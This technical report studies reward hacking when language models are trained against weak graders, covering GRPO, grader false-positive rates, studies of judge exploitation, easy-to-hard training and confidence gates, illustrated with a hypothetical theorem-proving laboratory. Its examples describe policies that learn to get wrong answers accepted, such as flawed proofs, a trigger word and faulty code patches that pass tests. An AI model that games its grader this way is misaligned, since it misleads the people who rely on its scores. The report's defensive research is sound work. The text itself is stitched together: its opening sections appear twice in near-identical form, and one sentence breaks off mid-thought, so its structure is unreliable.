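# Training a model with reward only where a weak grader is reliable

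## The problem and the proposed remedy

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the final answer with a key, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer) or a second language model that acts as judge. All of these make mistakes, and the update depends only on the score, so the policy can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. One remedy is to give reward only where measurements show that the grader is reliable.

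A hypothetical laboratory trains a model to prove theorems and uses a language model to check the proofs. The checker judges half-page proofs well but misses many of the gaps in ten-page proofs. Real checkers have much the same weakness. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of how well panels of models judge reasoning, explains that a longer solution has more places where a subtle error can go unnoticed and a longer chain of steps to follow.

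### How a wrong answer earns reward

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, describe the usual training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. The push that an answer then receives, its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

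Suppose the policy writes eight proofs of a theorem and the checker accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets +1.73 and each rejected proof −0.58. The update makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. If one of the two has a gap in the middle, it still gets +1.73, exactly as much as the sound one. (If the checker accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that theorem.)

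Wrong answers get harder to catch as the model that writes them gets better. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves in their solutions, while a strong model tends to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

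That study did not train a model, but training can produce the same effect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on grade-school arithmetic problems using its own verdicts as the training signal. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning, so the size of the gap reflects a setup that was especially vulnerable to this effect.

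A policy does not have to be more capable than its grader to exploit it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that were mostly larger. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy listed these numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Across 12 pairings, the depth of the exploitation tracked how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones at the start of training. Wang could not show that the gap in ability between policy and judge determined the pace of exploitation. A "weak grader" is therefore best understood as one that cannot reliably judge some of the problems the policy has to solve, whatever its size.

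The general name for the failure is reward hacking. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. A policy trained with a grader hacks its reward when it raises the grader's score without doing the intended task better.

### False positives, false negatives and calibration

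A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls any accepted wrong answer a "hack". Here, a single false positive is a mistake by the grader, and it becomes part of reward hacking once training makes the policy produce more answers like it.

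The two rates together determine how much a score tells the policy. A right answer earns reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi call the difference J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

In a hypothetical example, the policy writes 1,000 of the ten-page proofs, and 50 are correct. The checker wrongly rejects 30% of the correct proofs and wrongly accepts 30% of the flawed ones, so it rewards 35 correct proofs and 285 flawed ones. Although 89% of the rewarded proofs are flawed, J (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.4, so a correct proof is still more likely to earn reward than a flawed one. If the errors were random, training would slowly move the policy toward writing correct proofs.

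Errors that follow a pattern are far more dangerous than errors that don't, because the policy can learn the pattern. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. The policy did not exploit a version of the error that occurred only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward. The checker's trouble with long proofs is dangerous in the same way, because the policy controls their length.

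The problem is even worse when the policy cannot produce a correct answer. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a real case.

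## The problem and the proposed remedy

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program that compares the final answer with a key, a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer) or a second language model that acts as judge. All of these make mistakes, and the update depends only on the scores, so a policy can learn to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. One remedy is to give reward only where measurements show that the grader is reliable.

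A hypothetical laboratory trains a model to prove theorems and uses a language model to check the proofs. The checker judges half-page proofs well but misses many of the gaps in ten-page proofs. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a study of how well panels of models judge reasoning, explains that longer solutions are harder to judge because they have more places where a subtle error can go unnoticed and a longer chain of steps to follow.

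### How a wrong answer earns reward

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, describe a widely used training procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. The push that an answer then receives, its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

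Suppose the policy writes eight proofs of a theorem and the checker accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets +1.73 and each rejected proof −0.58. The update makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. If one of the two has a gap in the middle, it still gets +1.73, exactly as much as the sound one. (If the checker accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that theorem.)

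Wrong answers tend to get harder to catch as the model that writes them gets better. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves in their solutions, while a strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

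That study involved no training, but training can have a similar effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on grade-school arithmetic problems, using the model's own verdicts as the training signal. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning, so the size of the gap reflects an especially vulnerable setup.

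This can happen even when the policy is no more capable than its grader. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that were at least as large in all but one of 12 pairings. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy set out these numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. The depth of the exploitation correlated with how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones at the start. Wang could not show that the gap in ability between policy and judge determined how fast the exploitation developed. A "weak grader" is therefore best understood as one, of any size, that cannot reliably judge some of the problems the policy has to solve.

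The general name for the failure is reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. A policy trained with a grader hacks its reward when it raises the grader's score without doing the intended task better.

### False positives, false negatives and calibration

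A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers rejected. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls any accepted wrong answer a "hack", but in this report a single false positive is only a mistake by the grader. It becomes part of reward hacking once training makes the policy produce more answers like it.

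Together the two rates determine how much a score tells the policy. A right answer earns reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi write the difference as J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

In an invented example, the policy writes 1,000 ten-page proofs, of which 50 are correct, and the checker has a 30% error rate on both correct and flawed proofs. It accepts 35 correct proofs and 285 flawed ones, so 89% of the rewarded proofs are flawed. But a correct proof is still more likely to earn reward than a flawed one (70% versus 30%, so J is 0.4). If the errors were random, training would probably still improve the policy, but more slowly.

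Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because the policy can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the word "python" triggered a false acceptance. The policy's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it brought too little reward. The policy could also learn to exploit the checker's trouble with long proofs, because it controls how long its proofs are.

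When the policy produces no correct answers, even a fairly low false-positive rate does harm. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 candidate proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven. Training on those verdicts would have rewarded only flawed proofs. Neither a reference solution in the prompt nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed the problem.

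Many graders also attach a confidence to their verdicts. A grader is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that nine in ten of the proofs it marks correct with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on the set of answers being graded. The checker could be calibrated on half-page proofs but badly overconfident on ten-page ones, and it could lose its calibration during training as the policy's proofs change. A confident error is a bad answer that the grader accepts with high confidence.

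The reliable region is the set of problems or answers on which the grader's measured error rate is acceptably low. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) made such a measurement on a programming test suite in real use, locating its false positives task by task before training began.

### Three ways to withhold reward

The laboratory could train the model only on easier theorems, those with short known proofs, where the checker has a good record.

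The laboratory could also keep all the theorems and use only the checker's confident verdicts. The checker scores every proof, and a threshold (a confidence gate) discards any verdict below, say, 95% confidence. The laboratory sets the gate and can adjust it without changing the checker.

Another option is to let the grader abstain by answering "cannot judge" instead of "correct" or "incorrect". The grader then decides which answers to judge. Some human graders already do this. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, allowed its judges to abstain when they lacked the expertise or found a proof too complex or convoluted. A grader's coverage is the share of answers it marks correct or incorrect.

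Withholding reward is different from giving a reward of zero. In the group of eight proofs above, a proof with zero reward had an advantage of −0.58, so the update made it less likely. An answer whose reward is withheld should have no direct effect on the update. The update can still change that answer's probability indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, and changing those of the graded answers changes the total left for the rest.

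The more important difference is between choosing problems and choosing answers, because only in the second case can the policy influence whether it gets a grade. A rule that selects theorems depends only on the theorem, and the laboratory applies it before the policy writes anything. A confidence gate or an abstention also depends on the proof, which the policy writes.

The way the laboratory handles abstentions can influence which flawed proofs the model learns to write. If the laboratory drops every proof on which the checker abstains, a flawed half-page proof is rejected and becomes less likely, but the same argument spread over ten convoluted pages gets an abstention and avoids the penalty. If an abstention counts as a rejection, training favours whatever the checker is confident about, including flawed proofs in a style it tends to accept.

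Choosing problems closes off this route, but it doesn't guarantee reliable grading, because the laboratory controls only the question and the checker's errors also depend on the answer. The policy can still write a ten-page answer to a theorem that has a half-page proof in the textbook, and the checker will judge that answer as badly as any other of its length.

### Where the idea comes from

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016, drawing on an informal essay by one of them. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them. The visible episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may request the ones that would teach it most. The simplest baseline trains only on the episodes with visible rewards, which makes learning slow. The aim is to learn from the other episodes too, for instance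 by training a model to predict the missing rewards. In one of their toy examples, an early version of the answer selection problem, an agent playing a video game might have to take a special action, such as pausing, before it can see its score.

In earlier work, some episodes had no reward because careful human evaluation of every episode would take too long, but the evaluations that did arrive would be right. With a weak grader, reward is missing where the grader's verdict would be untrustworthy, so the episodes without reward differ systematically from those with it. In the laboratory, the episodes without reward are all the long proofs.

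Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, asked what a strong model learns from a supervisor that is often wrong. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels and, for comparison, another copy of the larger model on correct ones. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

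PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. An extra training term that rewarded the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Students also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes, and when they were much larger than the supervisor, their accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass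 through the data.

These results have since been followed by work such as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), which explains theoretically how a student can surpass its teacher. The earlier results bear on withheld reward only indirectly, because Burns and colleagues gave the student a label for every example and did not study the reinforcement learning step. But they used the name "easy-to-hard generalization" for the related case in which the supervisor labels easy examples reliably and hard ones not at all.

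The confidence gate has a similar origin. In an Alignment Forum post responding to the experiment, Ansh suggested training a reward model only on comparisons that a human rater felt confident about. The post also objects to sorting problems by difficulty. Some fields may be easy to check because people have worked on them longer. Ansh's example is secure cryptography, which may be as hard as AI safety research but much easier to evaluate. If so, a weak grader can be reliable on some hard problems.

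### What the method has to answer

Even inside the reliable region, a low grader error rate measured before training describes only the answers the policy was writing then. Training may leave the grader's confident errors as common as before, make them a larger share of a shrinking number of bad answers, or make them more common among all answers. Easy problems also do not clearly make the grader stricter. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognized correct answers more reliably on easy problems but were not consistently better at rejecting wrong ones.

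Easy problems do help in another way, because the policy gets fewer of them wrong. Zhou points out that the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most the policy's error rate. In a single run where the policy could write out its reasoning and began at 84% accuracy, the excess after training was 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the low-accuracy setting. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

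Another question is how the policy behaves outside the region, on problems where it got no reward. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and then tested them on new questions. Rewarding a wrong answer mostly affected only the model's answer to that question, but a judge's doubt about a whole kind of question also affected how the model handled new questions of that kind. Among 750 training questions, one model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When Yue and Vance switched the grader's verdict on those twelve answers from accept to reject, the share of other such capitals that the model knew but refused to give rose from 5% to 90%. Because the grader rejected the twelve answers outright, the experiment doesn't show what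 a policy learns about a kind of problem on which it never gets a verdict, such as theorems with long proofs.

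## Setting the limit by problem difficulty

The simplest way to avoid training a policy on its grader's mistakes is to leave out hard problems. To do this, the laboratory with the proof checker needs a measure of difficulty, of which there are many, and evidence that the checker grades easier theorems more accurately, which is much scarcer.

### What "easy" can mean

Difficulty has no standard definition. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses seven measures of it on four sets of questions. Three rest on human judgement: the school grade at which a pupil should be able to answer, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, and the kind of thinking a question demands, on a scale from remembering to evaluating. Three are counts: words in the question, characters in the answer, and reasoning steps in the solution. The last is the average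 probability that models give to the right answer after fine-tuning on increasing amounts of data.

Model accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, so each captures some real aspect of difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another. A theorem may count as easy on one measure because undergraduates learn it, and as hard on another because its proof has 14 steps. For the proof checker, the number of steps is probably the relevant measure.

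A laboratory can also define difficulty by results, such as the share of models that solve a problem or the share of the policy's own attempts that succeed. The policy's success rate takes little extra compute to measure, because training produces the attempts anyway, but it changes during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked difficulty during GRPO training and found large changes for individual problems, not always in one direction. Many problems could move into or out of a particular difficulty band while the overall ranking stayed fairly stable. An easy set chosen by the policy's success rate at the start would therefore go out of date during the run.

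### How an item-response estimate works

Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied it with language models as the test-takers. They collected existing results from a public leaderboard, covering between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six benchmarks, and fitted the simplest version, the Rasch model:

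P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher the chance is 73%, and if it is two units lower the chance is 12%.

The estimate starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. Any set of abilities and difficulties gives a probability for each cell, and the fitting procedure adjusts these values until the results in the table are as probable as possible. If all the models had an ability of zero, a question that 80% of them solve would get a difficulty of −1.39, and one that 20% solve would get +1.39. Kordi and colleagues used a Bayesian variant, which estimates a range for each value and takes the average.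 They then sorted each benchmark by difficulty and divided it into ten equal bins.

When every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as the share of models that solve them. It is more useful when different models answered different questions, because it accounts for some questions having gone to stronger models. More elaborate versions did worse here. One, with extra parameters for guessing and for mistakes by able models, placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

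Difficulty for models was only weakly related to difficulty for people. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps had a moderate rank correlation with the item-response estimate of difficulty on grade-school arithmetic (0.49) but almost none on competition mathematics (−0.08). A third-grade question about a force that pushes a rolling ball in its direction of travel was in the hardest bin, and an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest.

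### Easy to solve, badly graded

All of these measures describe the problem or the model that solves it, not the grader. Software repair is a good place to check whether that matters, because the grader there is a fixed set of tests. In the SWE-bench benchmarks, an agent receives a description of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests from the project.

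In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that such tests accept. They had GPT-5 write more tests for the code around each fault. They also had it write plausible but wrong patches and, for those that passed, further tests to catch them. Then they ran the stronger tests on patches that leading agents had already submitted.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (sample) |
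|---|---|---|
| Best agent's original score on the full benchmark | 78.80% | 45.89% |
| Tasks where a patch that had passed now failed | 251 of 500 (50.2%) | 97 of 150 (64.7%) |
| Average fall in agents' scores | 14.56 points | 16.46 points |

Verified is the much easier benchmark for current agents, but its tests were still weak on half the tasks. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed its original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger tests. In one task, the patched code had to send a database password to another program as text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed even though they failed on a password stored as a number.

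These figures also give a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. Thirty agents attempted 500 tasks each, so 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong and the stronger tests are right, the original tests accepted 2,184 of 6,143 wrong attempts, or about 36%. A policy trained on these tasks would succeed often but would still be rewarded for a good deal of faulty code.

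Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the stronger tests required details of the reference solution and could reject correct patches. They repaired those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, 15% of those that had passed the original tests. The comparison with Pro is less exact because the Pro sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which raises the share of tasks with an exposed weakness, and had patches from 13 agents instead of 30, which probably lowers that share. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that difficulty and test strength are "orthogonal", but they show that a high success rate is not evidence of strict tests.

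Other features may locate a grader's errors better than difficulty does. Among large projects in Verified, the share of tasks with an exposed weakness ranged from 28% (scikit-learn) to 80% (Sphinx), so a laboratory might do better to select tasks by project. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) sorted mathematics problems by how easily a program can check the final answer. A very hard problem can be easy to check if its answer is a whole number, and a simple one can be hard to check if its answer has many equivalent forms.

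The theorem laboratory should therefore treat difficulty as only a candidate for the limit. It should have mathematicians judge the current policy's proofs at each difficulty level, then calculate the checker's false-positive rate. This takes the most work at the easy levels, because flawed proofs are rare there. Even if the checker accepts none of 60 flawed proofs, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence). If the policy gets 95% of easy theorems right, the mathematicians must read about 1,200 proofs to find those 60.

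### Two procedures with the same name

Researchers use the phrase "easy-to-hard generalization" for two different procedures, and they have opposite implications for reward hacking.

- **An easy-trained policy** trains only on easy problems. The grader gives no reward on hard ones, and the hope is that skill carries over.
- **An easy-trained grader** learns from easy problems and then rewards the policy's answers to hard ones. The hope is that judgement carries over.

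Training on easy problems withholds reward only when the model being trained is the policy, not the grader. A grader trained on easy problems still grades hard ones, where no one has checked its verdicts, and the policy trains against those verdicts. If the proof checker learned from half-page proofs and then graded ten-page ones, the laboratory would again be rewarding the policy where the grader may be unreliable.

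### Does an easy-trained policy improve on hard problems?

Hase and colleagues gave early grounds for optimism. They showed a model either easy or hard examples with correct answers and tested it on hard questions. In the main experiments, Llama-2-70b saw eight or ten examples in its prompt. In others, they fitted a small classifier to the model's internal states or fine-tuned a small set of added weights, using 160 examples. The baseline was the same model without any examples. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered, resembles the one that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervisors:

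SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions, measured with easy examples, no examples and hard examples, respectively. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grew. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

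One of their experiments is directly relevant to withholding reward. It assumed that hard examples are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On the high-school and college science questions, once the error rates reached 10% for easy examples and 20% for hard ones, training on easy examples gave better accuracy on the hard questions than training on hard examples. A smaller amount of reliable supervision can therefore work better than supervision on the hard problems that contains more mistakes. However, the experiment varied only how often the labels were wrong, not whether the errors followed a pattern that a policy could learn to exploit.

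Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They do not claim that the examples teach new skills, so the theorem laboratory should be cautious. Short proofs may help a policy use techniques it already knows on longer proofs, but they may not teach it a technique that appears only in long ones. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

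Kordi and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one difficulty bin at a time and tested each on the other nine. Gains shrank as the test bin got further from the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins, but its performance deteriorated quickly from the middle of the scale upward. When the training and test bins were far apart, accuracy could fall below that of the model before fine-tuning. Training on hard bins did not reliably help on easy ones either. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models showed hardly any. Grade-school science questions produced almost no gain on either easier or harder bins.

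The two studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently, as Kordi and colleagues suggest. If human ratings barely track how hard problems are for models, a set that people call easy already contains many problems that are hard for models, and training on it is less restricted than it seems. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their model-based measure. The finer bins used by Kordi and colleagues also matter, because ten bins allow a comparison between the easiest and hardest tenths of a benchmark. Hase and colleagues mostly compared broader groups, and they too saw a decline when they widened the gap in difficulty.

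The two studies also measure success differently. SGR compares the gain from easy examples with the gain from hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Suppose a model scores 50% without examples, 52% with hard ones and 51.8% with easy ones. The SGR is then 90%, although the easy examples raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. Both studies could be right if neither kind of example helps much.

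Fine-tuning can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to problem difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the solutions supplied with a competition mathematics benchmark, accuracy dropped significantly for every model. They had to replace those solutions with correct ones in the models' own style. Examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights and carry less of this risk.

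### Evidence from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own attempts, so unfamiliar solutions are mostly no longer a problem. But the success rate of those attempts now matters.

*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) comes closest to the laboratory's plan. It used GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and compared training on levels 1 to 3 with training on all five. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 29.0% on level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, and 24.9% after training on all levels. The run on levels 1 to 3 took about 45% as many training steps as the full run. Training on a random subset of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set, so the shorter run does not explain the advantage.

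Other studies favour problems of medium difficulty. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training on problems that the policy solved sometimes, but not nearly always, gave the best average score in all three model settings, though it beat the full training set by less than one point each time. Training only on hard problems lowered the average by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) found that easier problems help more early in training and harder ones help more once progress levels off.

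In contrast, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that policies trained only on hard problems learned much more slowly but did better on problems the original model could not solve, measured by whether at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. The proposed explanation is that easy problems produce larger updates, so training on a mixture favours them at the expense of hard ones. Kordi and colleagues cite a similar result by Pikus and colleagues (2025), who got the best performance from GRPO by training on the hardest examples.

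These findings conflict less than they appear to. A policy can become more reliable on problems it sometimes solves without becoming able to solve new ones, and average accuracy mostly measures reliability. "Hard" also covers both problems the policy occasionally solves and problems it never solves, and only the first kind gives it correct answers to learn from.

A laboratory that withholds reward above a certain difficulty probably loses little at first and more later. Once the policy solves nearly all the easy theorems, most groups of proofs provide no learning signal, and the theorems that could still teach it something may lie beyond the limit. The best training problems are then those that the policy sometimes gets wrong and the checker still grades well, and there may not be many of them. The reinforcement learning studies don't show how many such problems there are, because they used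 problems whose answers a program can verify. They measure what the policy loses by skipping hard problems but not how much reward hacking it avoids.

### Rewarding hard answers with an easy-trained grader

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the more ambitious procedure on MATH in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and used the solutions and answers for those levels, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their grader was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They trained both the grader and the initial policy on easy problems. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the skill of judging should generalize better to harder problems.

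They first used the grader without further training the policy. The policy writes many solutions to each problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the grader's score. With a 34-billion-parameter model and 1,024 solutions per problem, this re-ranking reached 52.5% on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems. A majority vote over 256 solutions had reached 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. The grader was useful on problems harder than those it was trained on.

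Re-ranking optimizes only weakly against the grader, because the policy never learns which mistakes score well. Even so, weighted voting did better than picking the highest-scoring solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that picking by top score over-optimizes the reward, selecting for the grader's errors as well as for quality.

They then used the grader in reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Of the three algorithms they tried, the best results came from PPO, which samples new answers throughout training, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The best runs reached 34.0% on MATH500, slightly above the previous best of 33.0%, which had used problems of all levels. The results look less impressive when broken down by difficulty.

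| Training of the 7B policy | Easy test problems | Hard test problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| DPO on easy problems, answer key and grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| PPO on all problems, grader alone on hard ones | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO on all problems, grader alone on hard ones | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

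MATH500 contains 238 problems from levels 1 to 3 and 262 from levels 4 and 5. The rise from 28.8% to 34.0% is a net gain of 26 problems, of which 23 were easy and three were hard. A gain of three problems out of 262 could easily be chance. DPO on easy problems alone also scored the same as PPO on all problems, so the table provides no evidence that rewarding hard answers helped. PPO improved when Sun and colleagues added hard problems, but they added the grader in the same step, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

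The two DPO runs make a cleaner comparison. The policy solved 42 hard test problems when it trained only on easy problems, but 28 when it also trained on hard problems with the easy-trained grader as the only source of reward there. Exploitation of the grader is a doubtful explanation for most of this drop, because the policy still solved only 32 when Sun and colleagues also supplied the answer key for the hard problems. The drop may have more to do with training a weak policy on problems it rarely solves.

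Sun and colleagues decided when to stop each run by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, which required correct answers to the hard problems. A real laboratory might not have this safeguard. If it can't grade hard problems reliably, it can't tell when accuracy on them begins to fall while the grader's score keeps rising.

### What accuracy on hard problems leaves unknown

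A test score can improve while reward hacking gets worse, because the score doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepts. In a hypothetical example, a policy attempts 1,000 hard problems before training and solves 150, and the grader accepts 20% of the 850 wrong answers, or 170. After training, the policy solves 160, but the grader accepts 60% of the 840 wrong answers, or 504. Accuracy has risen by one percentage point, while the number of accepted wrong answers has nearly tripled.

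The 34.0% that Sun and colleagues report is compatible with either outcome. They judged the grader mainly by how much it improved re-ranking, not by how many wrong solutions it accepted before and after training. One question in their paper asks for the surface area, in square inches, of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. The correct answer is 864. Before PPO, the policy wrote a paragraph of explanation and answered 6. Afterwards, it wrote a series of very short steps, most of them beginning with "So", and again answered 6. Its style had changed so much that the grader was now scoring text quite unlike what it had seen before. Both answers count as wrong, so accuracy can't show whether the grader scored the later one higher.

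Theorem proving adds a difficulty because a proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key. Even in competition mathematics, faulty reasoning can lead to an answer that matches the key.

A policy trained only on easy problems is less likely to produce convincing mistakes on hard ones, because training never directly rewards such mistakes there. The policy can still learn to exploit the grader on easy problems and may carry the habit over to hard ones, especially if the easy set contains misleading features that happen to accompany high scores. The experiments of Hase and Kordi and their colleagues provide little evidence about this risk, because they used correct labels and had no grader for a policy to exploit. To find out whether it happens, the laboratory would have to collect the policy's wrong answers at each level of difficulty, before and after training, and compare how many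 the checker accepts.

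## Setting the limit by the grader's confidence

A confidence gate can separate a clean half-page proof from a rambling ten-page proof of the same theorem, which a limit on difficulty can't do. This works only if the checker's confidence drops when the checker is likely to be wrong, so the laboratory has to measure whether it does.

### Choosing a threshold

The laboratory needs proofs whose correctness it can establish without the checker. It takes 1,000 proofs from the current policy, each of a different theorem, and has mathematicians judge them. The checker grades the same proofs and attaches a confidence to each verdict. For every possible gate, the laboratory then counts the verdicts that remain and the flawed proofs among those the checker accepted. Invented results might look like this:

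| Gate | Coverage | Proofs accepted | Flawed proofs among them | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 400 | 80 (20%) | 24% |
| 80% | 70% | 290 | 29 (10%) | 13% |
| 95% | 40% | 160 | 4 (2.5%) | 5.6% |
| 99% | 15% | 60 | 0 (0%) | 4.9% |

On a plot of error against coverage, error normally falls as the gate gets stricter. The last column shows the highest true error rate that is plausible given each count. If the laboratory tolerates 5%, it must use the 99% gate, which discards 85% of the verdicts. The 95% gate had only four flawed proofs in 160, but its true error rate could still be above 5%. The laboratory should then confirm the chosen gate on fresh proofs, because its results on the sample used to choose it are probably due in part to luck.

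The table shows how many accepted proofs are flawed because these mistakes earn reward. Wrong rejections need a separate count, since they push the policy away from correct proofs.

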